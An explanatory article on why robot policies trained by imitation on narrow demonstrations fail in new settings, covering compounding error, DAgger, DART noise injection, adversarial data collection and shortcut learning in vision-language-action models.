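# Why robots trained on narrow demonstrations fail in varied homes and workplaces

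## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what makes the data narrow

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot through it, while equipment records the robot's camera images and joint readings and how the person moves the robot. A neural network then learns from these recordings to produce similar movements without the person. The method suits tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as folding laundry or clearing a kitchen counter, and an industry has grown up around it. By the end of June 2026, China had opened more than 70 sites for training robots on physical tasks, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

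A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements, and a demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. A policy can do very well where its demonstrations were recorded and badly elsewhere. In *HumDex* (Heng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an operator wearing motion trackers and sensor gloves steered a humanoid robot through picking up a bread roll and placing it in a basket. The policy was trained on 50 of these demonstrations, all with the roll at one fixed position on a plain table. It succeeded in 29 of 30 trials under the same conditions, but in only 9 to 12 of 30 when the researchers changed one thing about the scene.

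### From recording to policy

The usual recording method is teleoperation, in which a person works controls linked to the robot while a computer logs the camera images and the robot's state and actions from moment to moment (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a cheap desktop arm learned to drop a green ball into a basket from demonstrations that averaged 17 seconds, or 514 frames at 30 frames a second. Each frame holds two camera images, the positions of six joints and the six joint targets the operator commanded. For the bread robot, each frame holds one camera image, the joint positions of the body and hands, and a command of 75 numbers (20 for each hand and 35 for the body).

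Behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, treats every frame as a separate exercise: given this observation, predict what the demonstrator did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. Pool the frames of all demonstrations into $M$ pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, where $s_j$ is the observation and $a_j$ the demonstrator's action. Then look for network parameters $\theta$ that make the average squared error small:

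$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\mu(s_j,\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu(s_j,\theta)$ is the action the policy predicts. Each training step takes a small random batch of pairs, calculates which change to $\theta$ would reduce the error on that batch, and changes $\theta$ slightly in that direction. Many current policies predict a sequence of actions at once, including the bread policy, which is an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). In Cowling's set-up, an ACT policy predicted 100 actions at a time, so the arm moved for just over three seconds before the next camera image could affect what it did.

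The sum includes only the recorded frames. Because the roll is at the same spot in all 50 episodes, a network can get a low error by finding the roll in the image and reaching for it, or by repeating one fixed reach whatever the image shows. A low error therefore doesn't show which of these the network learned, or whether it responds to the roll or to the bare table around it. Responding to the table is an example of what researchers call a shortcut.

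The bread policy started from an image encoder with general visual training and learned everything about movement from those 50 episodes. Many developers start instead with a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an account of teaching two robot arms to fold T-shirts, describes the method most laboratories follow. They pretrain a model on large collections of data from many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set from their own robot and task. Pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. With 12 demonstrations of the green-ball task, Cowling got 16 successes in 40 trials from a VLA called π0.5 and 1 in 40 from an ACT policy trained from scratch. With 100 demonstrations, the ACT policy reached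 37 in 40, while π0.5 was near 70%. This comparison covers only one task on one arm, and the fixed training length may have limited π0.5. Fine-tuning still consists of imitating recorded actions, so the data a VLA learns from at that stage can also be narrow.

### Why a good fit can still fail on the robot

Engineers normally check a trained network by measuring its error on data held back from training. This works well for a network that labels photographs, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. A robot's actions, however, affect what it observes next. If a reach stops a centimetre short, the hand ends up somewhere the demonstrator's hand never was, so the next prediction is less reliable and the error can grow from step to step (compounding error). Held-back demonstrations contain only situations produced by a person's control, so a low error on them doesn't show how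 well the policy will handle the situations its own actions create.

A policy's error on held-back data can be a very poor guide to how often it succeeds. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared saved versions of a policy on a simulated task called Square. The best version succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the version with the lowest error on held-back data succeeded 2.7% of the time.

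Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, looked for the same gap on the physical arm, using 930 trials of the green-ball task, and found a specific cause for much of it. The policy with the lowest error on held-back data, a type that generates movements by repeatedly removing random noise, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting position. Each demonstration had begun with a pause, typically about 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved, so a policy could predict those frames correctly by holding still. On the robot, no operator starts the movement, so the camera view stays the same and the policy keeps holding still. Matched versions succeeded in 2 of 40 trials when trained with the pauses and in 34 of 70 when Cowling cut them from the training data.

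Lighting contributed to that failure. The room was dimmer during the trials than during recording, and in a brighter room the same untrimmed policies started moving in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. A difference like this between the situations in the training data and those in use is called distribution shift.

Cowling's error scores are not directly comparable across all four types of policy because some predicted further into the future than others. However, π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, predicted the same distance ahead. After 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 5.11 and 4.98, but their success rates were 73% and 38%. Nearly all the difference in success came from SmolVLA failing to start.

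*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts errors only in the parts of a demonstration that decide the outcome. This measure matched success on the robot more closely than the ordinary average error does, but it still uses recordings, so it cannot capture how the robot's own actions change the scene.

### Five kinds of narrowness

Demonstrations are narrow when they vary little in the place, the objects, the starting positions, the movements, or whether any mistakes remain in the recordings. Heng and colleagues tested the bread policy on three of these factors, one at a time.

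Place covers everything around the task, including background, lighting, table height and camera position. When the researchers changed only the tablecloths, the policy fell to 9 successes in 30, even though the roll, its position and the required movement stayed the same. A customer's kitchen would differ from the training setting in many more ways.

When other items replaced the roll, the policy succeeded in 10 of 30 trials. This result is harder to interpret because a hand that closes correctly on a bread roll may close wrongly on a leaf, even if the policy locates the leaf perfectly. The project's human recordings used a leaf, an apple and a banana as the alternatives.

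The policy succeeded in 12 of 30 trials with the roll at new positions. A policy that had learned only one fixed reach should have done worse, unless some of the new positions were close to the old one. Thirty trials are too few to show which of the three changes hurt most, but chance cannot explain a drop from 29 successes.

Data can also be narrow because the movements in it vary little, which the bread experiment did not test. The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* portrays an extreme case, Naveen Kumar, a worker in southern India who folds hand towels while wearing a camera on the forehead. Kumar must take each towel from a basket on the right using only the right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times, and put it in the left corner of the desk. After missing a step or taking more than a minute, Kumar has to start the fold again. This routine leaves almost no room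 for the movement to vary. The recordings involve no robot and are part of the growing trade in video of people at work.

It also removes mistakes, the last of the five. Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms for the San Francisco company Encord, pours the same cup of coffee hundreds of times a day and often spills. He told the Los Angeles Times in *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) that those attempts get deleted: "Typically, we don't want any mistakes".

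A dataset can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so calling it "diverse" tells readers little unless they know what varied. Cowling placed the ball at random but used one green ball, one mat and one operator. The Hugging Face team recorded more than 25 T-shirts against 8 backgrounds and changed the camera and robot heights between sessions, but asked every operator to fold in the same sequence.

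### An early test in homes

Roboticists worried about collecting data in too narrow a range of places well before the current wave of humanoids. In *Robot Learning in Homes*, Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) argued that laboratory data, with its white tablecloths and green backgrounds, lacked the variety a model needs to learn what to ignore. They built mobile arms for under $3,000 each, took them into six homes and collected about 28,000 grasps. Instead of using human demonstrations, the robots tried grasps on scattered objects and logged whether each one held, and the model learned to predict which grasps would hold.

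In three further homes, on 20 objects it had never handled, the model trained on home data grasped successfully 62.08% of the time, against 18.33% for a model trained on laboratory data. The difference probably overstates the benefit of home data, because the laboratory data came from another robot, a Baxter. Gupta and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with the same cheap arm and the same type of model throughout, in which models predicted whether recorded grasps had worked. On grasps from homes, the model trained on home data was correct 73.0% of the time, against 56.1% for one trained on data from a single laboratory setting. On laboratory grasps, both were correct about 71% of the time, so in that test training on more varied data did not reduce accuracy in the laboratory.

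### Why collectors record narrow data anyway

Moving a robot, its cameras and the rig that steers it is expensive, so collectors tend to bring the task to the robot. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a training centre in southern China where more than 100 humanoids stand in rows while a dozen people guide some of them through sorting crates and making coffee. A centre in Wuhan has a mock café, a pharmacy and a convenience store within a few steps of one another, according to the Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*. This arrangement provides many tasks, but a robot that learns to pour coffee there learns it at one counter. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* notes that most robotics datasets come from structured academic environments, which have a similar limit. Yang (2026), in *How filming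 your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports on a broader effort in which a company has about 4,000 people filming chores in households across 71 countries, but the videos show people and contain no robot actions.

Targets also encourage workers to repeat the same setup. A Beijing studio set a daily goal of 160 samples and ranked workers by productivity and accuracy on large screens, according to Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores*. Tesla expected at least four hours of usable footage from an eight-hour shift. One former worker's routine, according to Futurism's *Secret Elon Musk Lab Is Collecting Data on Every Human Activity*, was to step forward, wipe the table, return to a reset pose and repeat. Putting a cup back on its mark takes a couple of seconds, but rearranging the counter could take as long as recording several samples, and workers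 get no credit for it under a quota that counts only samples.

Repetition also makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, which matters when success is rare. Reuters reports that a novice trainer gets one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer gets one in 50. But with good equipment and a simple task, the bread robot's operator made 60 attempts in 27 minutes, and 55 of them worked.

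Consistent data is also easier to learn from, which is the best reason for keeping demonstrations narrow. When the Hugging Face team trained two VLAs on all 5,688 of its folding episodes, one succeeded in 40% of trials and the other in 20%, and neither managed to fold a crumpled shirt. The team suspected that operators had used too many different grips and strategies, leaving the policies indecisive. It then selected better recordings, added more uniform ones and changed the training method, and eventually reached 90%. Because the team made several changes at once and ran only 20 trials per model, it is unclear how much of the gain came from uniformity.

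Guides for newcomers often present this preference as a general rule. *Data Collection*, from the hardware maker Seeed, recommends starting every episode from a similar state, keeping the cameras fixed, and avoiding pauses and collisions. *Using the Stick to Collect Data*, from the home-robot project Dobb-E, gives nearly the opposite advice about starting points. It recommends making each demonstration different and starting from different points on a grid.

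Data collectors then filter the recordings. Hugging Face discarded episodes whose last frame did not show a properly folded shirt, and the founder of one data company told Yang that only about half the footage contractors submit is usable. Much of the discarded footage is worthless, and a policy trained on fumbling may learn to fumble. But rejecting whole attempts also removes footage of skilled operators recovering from a slip, such as by steadying the pot or going back for a dropped sleeve. Flores moves the mug and changes what stands around the coffee maker, but with the spills deleted, a policy trained on those recordings gets no example of what to do once coffee is on the counter.

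## Recording recoveries so that small errors do not grow

A policy needs examples of recovery because it will make small mistakes, and without such examples each mistake makes the next one more likely. For example, a robot might learn to put an orange on a plate from demonstrations in which the operator always gripped the orange on the first try. If the robot's hand arrives two centimetres too far to the left, the camera shows the orange where it never appeared at that stage of a demonstration, and the fingers close on air. In the recordings, closed fingers always held an orange and the hand always moved on to the plate, so the robot moves its empty hand to the plate and opens it.

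The problem is about as old as training by imitation. An early self-driving car that Pomerleau trained this way in the 1980s steered towards the edge of the road and could not get back, according to *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a paper on recording demonstrations with disturbances added.

### How the cost of a mistake adds up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst outcome. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator met. Then

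$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Ross and Bagnell also constructed an example in which the extra cost really grows this fast, so no better bound holds for every task.

An example with numbers shows why recovery matters so much. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.001 and $T$ be 300, which is ten seconds of movement at 30 steps a second, and assume that mistakes occur independently. The policy gets through all 300 steps without a mistake with probability $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%, so about 26% of attempts leave the demonstrated path at some point. If the policy never returns, it loses every step from the mistake onwards. The average number of lost steps per attempt is

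$$\sum_{t=1}^{300}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 41$$

because each term is the probability that the policy has left the path by step $t$. If the policy instead gets back in five steps, it loses about $300\times 0.001\times 5=1.5$ steps.

A policy that cannot recover would have to be far more accurate to do as well. Halving its error rate would cut the loss only from 41 steps to about 21. To lose only 1.5 steps, it could make only one mistake in about 30,000 steps. The gap grows with longer tasks. At 600 steps, the policy that never recovers loses about 149 steps, compared with about 3 for the one that does.

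In real tasks, the effect of an error depends on when it happens. A one-centimetre error hardly matters while an arm crosses an empty table, but it can ruin the attempt when the fingers close.

### DAgger: labelling the states the policy reaches

More demonstrations of the same kind help little, because they keep showing the path the policy has already left. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The engineers add these answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. In early rounds the expert can take over some steps, so that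 a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never meet.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations gathered over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the example above, the way back takes five steps, so $u$ is about 5 and the middle term is again 1.5.

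The advantage depends on $u$ being small. If the robot drops a glass, even the expert cannot recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. Recovery data therefore helps with mistakes that can be corrected, such as a crooked grasp or a dropped sleeve, but the policy has to get irreversible steps right the first time. The proof also assumes that the error measure is strongly convex, which is not true when training deep networks.

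Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A simple linear model set the steering five times a second from the game image. When it learned only from a human driver's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The model that copied it often got stuck right against obstacles, where the expert had never jumped. These are small models in games, so we can't tell from them how much a modern robot would gain, but the cause of failure is the same as in the orange example.

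DAgger is awkward to use on a physical robot. Laskey and colleagues list three difficulties: people find giving corrections tedious, a half-trained policy can take the robot into dangerous situations, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing. Robot companies more often use a related method in which an operator takes over when the robot is failing, including after the robot's release.

### What newer theory adds

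Plain behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid the $T^2$ penalty without any help from an expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies that assign a probability to every possible action. Training minimises the logarithmic loss, $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ summed over the recorded steps, which is large whenever the policy gave the demonstrator's action a low probability. With $n$ demonstrations, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

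$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps enters only through $R$. If each step can earn a reward, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the penalty.

The older analysis bounds the error at each step and multiplies it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability (26% in the worked example) that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during an attempt. This works because the policy and the demonstrator visit the same situations until they first disagree. In simulations of a walking figure and an Atari game, the imitating policies did no worse on longer attempts, as the theory predicts.

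The result depends on three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, one set of parameters must serve all steps, and the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation. Most robot policies meet the second condition. Human operators do not meet the third, because their movements vary and they often see things the robot's cameras do not. For demonstrators whose actions vary at random, Foster and colleagues proved that the quadratic penalty returns in the worst case, and that querying the expert does not remove it in general.

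Robot movements are continuous, which raises a further problem. A program choosing among four buttons can match the demonstrator exactly, but a network predicting a joint angle is always slightly off. It therefore matters whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.05, a tenth of a millimetre would become 13 millimetres after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can be unavoidable. Their proof uses two physical systems, with too few demonstrations for a learner to tell which one it is controlling. Each system has an expert who keeps it steady but whose reactions would destabilise the other system. Any policy that copies the demonstrations well will react to deviations in a way that makes them grow in at least one of the two systems.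 This can happen even when disturbances would die out on their own.

The proof assumes that the learner does not know the physics and produces a smooth, simple policy, one that computes a single action from the current state, possibly with random noise of a fixed kind. As a worst-case result, it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are in kitchens. If the physics itself can be unstable, though, on some tasks no method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can avoid this growth in errors, however complex the policy.

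However, Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning gives limited error growth when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert keeps the system steady. Spreading the data this way requires recordings that stray from the path and return.

### Why predicting several movements at once helps, and where it stops helping

Many robot policies already have a partial defence in action chunking, the practice of carrying out several predicted movements before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain when it works. Imagine two copies of a robot that start slightly apart and receive the same commands. The robot is stable if the copies drift together:

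$$\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert,\qquad \rho<1$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the states of the two copies at step $t$, and $C$ is a constant. In a stable system, the danger comes from an imperfect policy that reacts to every small deviation and reacts wrongly. A long enough chunk gives the deviation time to shrink before the policy reacts again. Zhang and colleagues proved that the total error then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in the learner's own implicit model of the physics. The necessary chunk is usually short.

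Their simulations support the explanation. In a difficult tool-hanging task, success rose sharply when the robot used chunking, carrying out more of its predicted movements before looking again. Predicting a long sequence but using only the first movement did not bring the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

Many policies output target positions, and a fast built-in controller pulls the arm towards each one. This steadies the arm but can't correct for a mug that has slipped in the fingers. A long chunk of actions can make a slip worse. In the three seconds between observations, Cowling's arm could carry an empty hand all the way to a plate. Chunking slows the growth of the robot's own errors, but the robot can learn to go back for the orange only from its training data.

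### Starting in bad positions

The simplest way to record a recovery is to begin the demonstration after something has gone wrong. The operator puts the robot's hand beside an orange with its fingers already closed, or lays a mug on its side, and then starts recording. The recording does not include the mistake that led to this position, so the policy cannot learn to make that mistake from it.

A good way to choose starting positions is to train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations, watch where it stalls or misses, and record new demonstrations from those points. As in DAgger, the new data covers the policy's own mistakes, but the operator does not have to label a moving robot's actions step by step. Varying only the arm's position before the task, as Dobb-E's guide recommends, covers fewer of these mistakes, because many happen halfway through.

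Recovery demonstrations add new situations, usually with a clear next move. Demonstrating many ways to do the same thing from the same situation is riskier. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Entropy* that varied paths increase success up to a point and then reduce it.

### Adding noise while a person demonstrates

Starting demonstrations in bad positions requires someone to guess which positions matter. DART, a method from Laskey and colleagues, uses random disturbances to find them instead. A computer adds noise to the operator's commands, so the robot repeatedly strays slightly and the operator steers it back.

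The noise should resemble the policy's own errors. DART therefore starts with a few clean demonstrations and trains a provisional policy $\hat\pi$ on them. It then measures how this policy's actions differ from the operator's:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ records how large the errors are in each direction of movement and which directions tend to have errors together. DART scales up the matrix to allow for the larger errors expected when the policy runs by itself, then draws noise with that pattern for the next demonstrations.

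Four people with robotics experience tried this on a Toyota robot that had to push boxes and bottles aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each final policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Policies trained only on clean demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time. The others learned from 10 clean demonstrations and 30 recorded with noise. They succeeded 79% of the time with noise at three times the measured variance, and 72% at six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was too much for the operators. Success meant finding the bottle and clearing a path to it, because a separate planner handled the grasp.

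In simulation, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks without letting a bad policy control the robot. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's score by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training scored more than 80% below the demonstrator. A physical humanoid would probably fall during a run that poor.

Zhang and colleagues later gave a firmer theoretical basis for adding noise to demonstrations. If the demonstrator can steady the system and the physics is smooth, training on an equal mixture of clean and disturbed runs keeps total error roughly proportional to $T$, even when the system would be unstable on its own. Plain random noise is enough because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so the data contains the most corrections where the policy most needs them. In their simulations,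 this method matched DAgger while needing only one round of data collection.

Laskey and colleagues, by contrast, found that untuned noise worked badly. Their noise was probably much stronger, which may explain the difference. It may also have helped that Zhang and colleagues kept clean runs in the mixture. When every training run is disturbed, the noise shifts the robot's typical path, and the policy sees too little of the undisturbed one. Once there were enough disturbed runs, their exact proportion made little difference.

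Both sets of simulations used trained networks as demonstrators, and noise does not tire or confuse a network. The drop from 79% to 72% is a better guide for human demonstrators, and it suggests keeping the noise modest. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may not suit very dexterous work.

### Having a second person disturb the scene

Noise in the commands moves the robot, but in homes, people and objects move too. For *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a second person interfere while an operator steered the robot. When the robot's hand came within 15 centimetres of a piece of fruit, the second person shifted or turned the fruit, so the operator had to adjust the grasp. The second person also moved the plates and changed the instruction partway through, such as by naming a different plate after the robot had picked up the fruit. When the operator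 missed and tried again, the researchers kept the retry in the data.

The team fine-tuned π0, a VLA, on 80 of these episodes and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 120 ordinary ones, which contained a similar number of frames. Averaged over still and disturbed scenes, the model trained on ordinary episodes succeeded 24% of the time, and the one trained on disturbed episodes succeeded 89% of the time. A fifth of the disturbed data was enough to reach 65%. The robot also tried again by itself after closing its hand on nothing, which the policy in the orange example could not do.

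The experiment does not show that recoveries caused all of this gain, because the disturbed data also included more varied fruit positions and table heights. In the ordinary demonstrations, the fruit lay near the centre of a table at its standard height. Under those conditions, the ordinary policy picked up the fruit in 10 of 10 trials. With the fruit anywhere else on the table, it failed every time, even though nobody touched the scene. It also scored zero when people moved objects during the task, but those trials placed fruit all over the table, where it would have failed anyway. A fairer test would scatter the fruit before every ordinary episode as well, so that only the disturbances differed. Until someone runs that test, the experiment supports the combination of varied positions, varied heights and recoveries, but does not show how much each contributed.

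The second person also costs money. Recording took about 53 minutes for the disturbed episodes and 50 for the ordinary ones, but the disturbed episodes needed two people, so labour roughly doubled. Huang and colleagues point out that the second person needs less skill and acts only occasionally. If the result with a fifth of the data holds up elsewhere, the method would still be cheaper for the same performance.

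Small models may not cope with such data. When Huang and colleagues trained an ACT policy on disturbed demonstrations of picking up a transparent cup, the policy handled changes better overall, but the robot's hand oscillated while grasping when the cup's height varied. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging depth and the limited capacity of a small network. They reported no success rates for this test, so it suggests a problem but doesn't show how large it is.

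### Keeping the correction without the mistake

Behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy every recorded action, so a recording of a mistake followed by a correction teaches both. If an operator reaches past the mug, stops and comes back, the frames before the stop teach the robot to reach past the mug. The pauses in Cowling's recordings did the same kind of harm.

When noise disturbs a demonstration, the computer can store either the command the operator intended or the disturbed command the robot carried out. In simulations on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the intended commands improved the policy, while training on strongly disturbed ones was "catastrophic". The robot went through the same situations in both cases and only the stored action differed, so a team that adds noise needs to check which command its software saves.

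Errors caused by noise or a second person are more practical to record than natural mistakes, because the operator's own commands are sensible throughout. Recordings of natural mistakes need editing. The simplest edit is to remove everything before the correction begins and keep the rest as a demonstration that starts in a bad position. This keeps more data than deleting the whole attempt, which is what Flores's team does when coffee spills.

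Chunking makes the cut slightly harder. A policy that predicts 100 movements at a time learns from each frame together with the 100 movements that followed it, so a frame recorded three seconds before the slip still has the slip in its target. If the early part of the attempt is worth keeping, the training software must ignore the bad movements in every chunk that includes them, which requires marking where they start and end. An operator can mark both moments with a button while recording. Otherwise, someone has to find them later by watching the footage.

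## Breaking false links between the scene and the action

Recovery demonstrations help a robot that slips while doing the right task, but not one that sets off towards the wrong object. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced this second failure on purpose in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They put a tissue bag and a snack bag in front of a robot arm and recorded 20 demonstrations of putting each bag on a plate. The tissue bag demonstrations were all filmed from the left, and the snack bag demonstrations from the right. The team fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then tested it with the pairings swapped. When the instruction named the snack bag but the view came from the left, the robot often went for the tissue bag.

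Both bags lay on the table in every demonstration, so the policy couldn't choose by seeing which one was there. It could choose by the instruction or by the camera angle, but in the training data both always indicated the same bag, so either rule predicts the recorded actions equally well. Another 2,000 demonstrations with the same pairings wouldn't change that.

Unlike compounding error, a shortcut can make the very first movement wrong, and the arm may then pick up the wrong bag smoothly. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, could detect the problem from the first camera image, before the robot moved. They took $h$, the network's internal values just before it produces an action, and calculated

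$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average of $h$ for the instructed task in its usual scene, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the current scene's usual task. A positive $m$ means the network is closer to doing the scene's usual task than the instructed one. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation in simulation, models with a higher $m$ attempted the wrong task more often (a rank correlation of 0.83).

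### Why training does not favour the instruction

*APT* (2026), a paper on improving how VLAs follow instructions, gives a short proof that ignoring the instruction can cost almost nothing in training. The proof uses entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two options has 1 bit of entropy, and an even choice among four has 2. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. If the image nearly gives the instruction away, the remaining uncertainty $H(\ell\mid v)$ is at most some small $\epsilon$, and

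$$0\le H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\epsilon$$

The difference in the middle is how much worse the best policy fits the data when it uses only the image instead of both the image and the instruction. In the bag experiment, the camera angle alone identifies the instruction, so the difference is zero. *LangForce* (2026) traces the same "vision shortcut" to datasets in which each scene nearly always has the same goal.

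*APT* adds that training will tend to settle on the image-only rule because it is simpler, but this tendency is stronger in some networks than in others. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on the same simulated data, in which each of two tasks had its own camera angle. When they swapped the pairings and the angles were far apart, π0.5 attempted the wrong task every time, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of those attempts, so avoiding the shortcut was not enough to do the task reliably.

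### Measuring the link

Xing and colleagues divide everything that differs between recordings into two groups. Task-relevant factors, $u$, determine the correct action, such as the instruction and the object's position. Task-irrelevant factors, $v$, do not, such as the camera angle and the background. A shortcut becomes available when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data. The team measures the link by normalised mutual information:

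$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The mutual information $I(u,v)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. The normalised version ranges from 0, when the factors have no link, to 1, when each fully determines the other.

Suppose a dataset combines recordings from two laboratories. Assume that each laboratory supplies half the data, that they have no tasks or camera angles in common, and that tasks and angles vary independently within each laboratory. Seeing the camera angle then tells you which laboratory made the recording, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing more about the task. So $I(u,v)=1$. The uncertainty about the task is 1 bit for the laboratory plus the average uncertainty within each one, $H(u)=1+\tfrac12[H(u_1)+H(u_2)]$, and the same holds for $v$. Substituting gives

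$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

If each laboratory records one task from one angle, $C=0$ and the link is 1. If each records four equally common tasks from four equally common angles, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the link falls to one third.

The ratio fell only because the total it is divided by grew, and the mutual information is still 1 bit. The camera angle still identifies the laboratory perfectly, but a policy must now use the instruction to choose among that laboratory's four tasks. It could still fail whenever someone requests one laboratory's task while the camera is at the other's angle. Reducing the mutual information requires the two sets of recordings to overlap.

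Large robot datasets overlap very little. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million episodes from many laboratories, but Xing and colleagues found that its sub-datasets shared only 165 of 182,158 tasks. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different sub-dataset. The assumption that scene and task are independent within each laboratory's data is less secure. In one sub-dataset from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around, and these changes coincided with changes of task.

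### What happened when researchers swapped the pairings

To test whether the link drives behaviour, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each task the arm puts a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl starts in a different place, such as a drawer or shelf. The team built two groups of demonstrations, each with its own starting places and its own range of camera angles. They then tested the arm on the starting places from one group, viewed from the camera angles of the other.

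The policies relied completely on the camera and never succeeded when the ranges were narrow and far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and raised success above zero. Policies stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one. This held for π0, for a small VLA called MiniVLA and for Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. Adding starting places to each group also helped the two VLAs but did not reduce Diffusion Policy's reliance on the shortcut.

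The team chose the angles to find the point where behaviour changed, so the results don't show how many degrees of variation are enough when collecting demonstrations. Widening the range of angles also brings the training views closer to the test view, which may explain some of the gain.

In the experiment with the two bags, reviewers gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its movement was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. On the swapped pairings, the original policy averaged 0.6 and succeeded 20% of the time. After the team added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, the average score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%.

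Another version used an image-generation model called ZeroNVS, instead of new recordings, to redraw each left-hand image as if from the right and vice versa. That gave a score of 0.15 and 55% success. With ten trials per condition, the gap between 55% and 75% could be chance, but the rise from 20% to 75% is too large for that.

The third object links the two sets of recordings because it appears in both views. The camera angle therefore no longer determines the task, and a policy has to use the instruction to fit the data. In this test, the policy then also used the instruction for the two bags, although the recordings still showed each bag being moved from only one camera angle.

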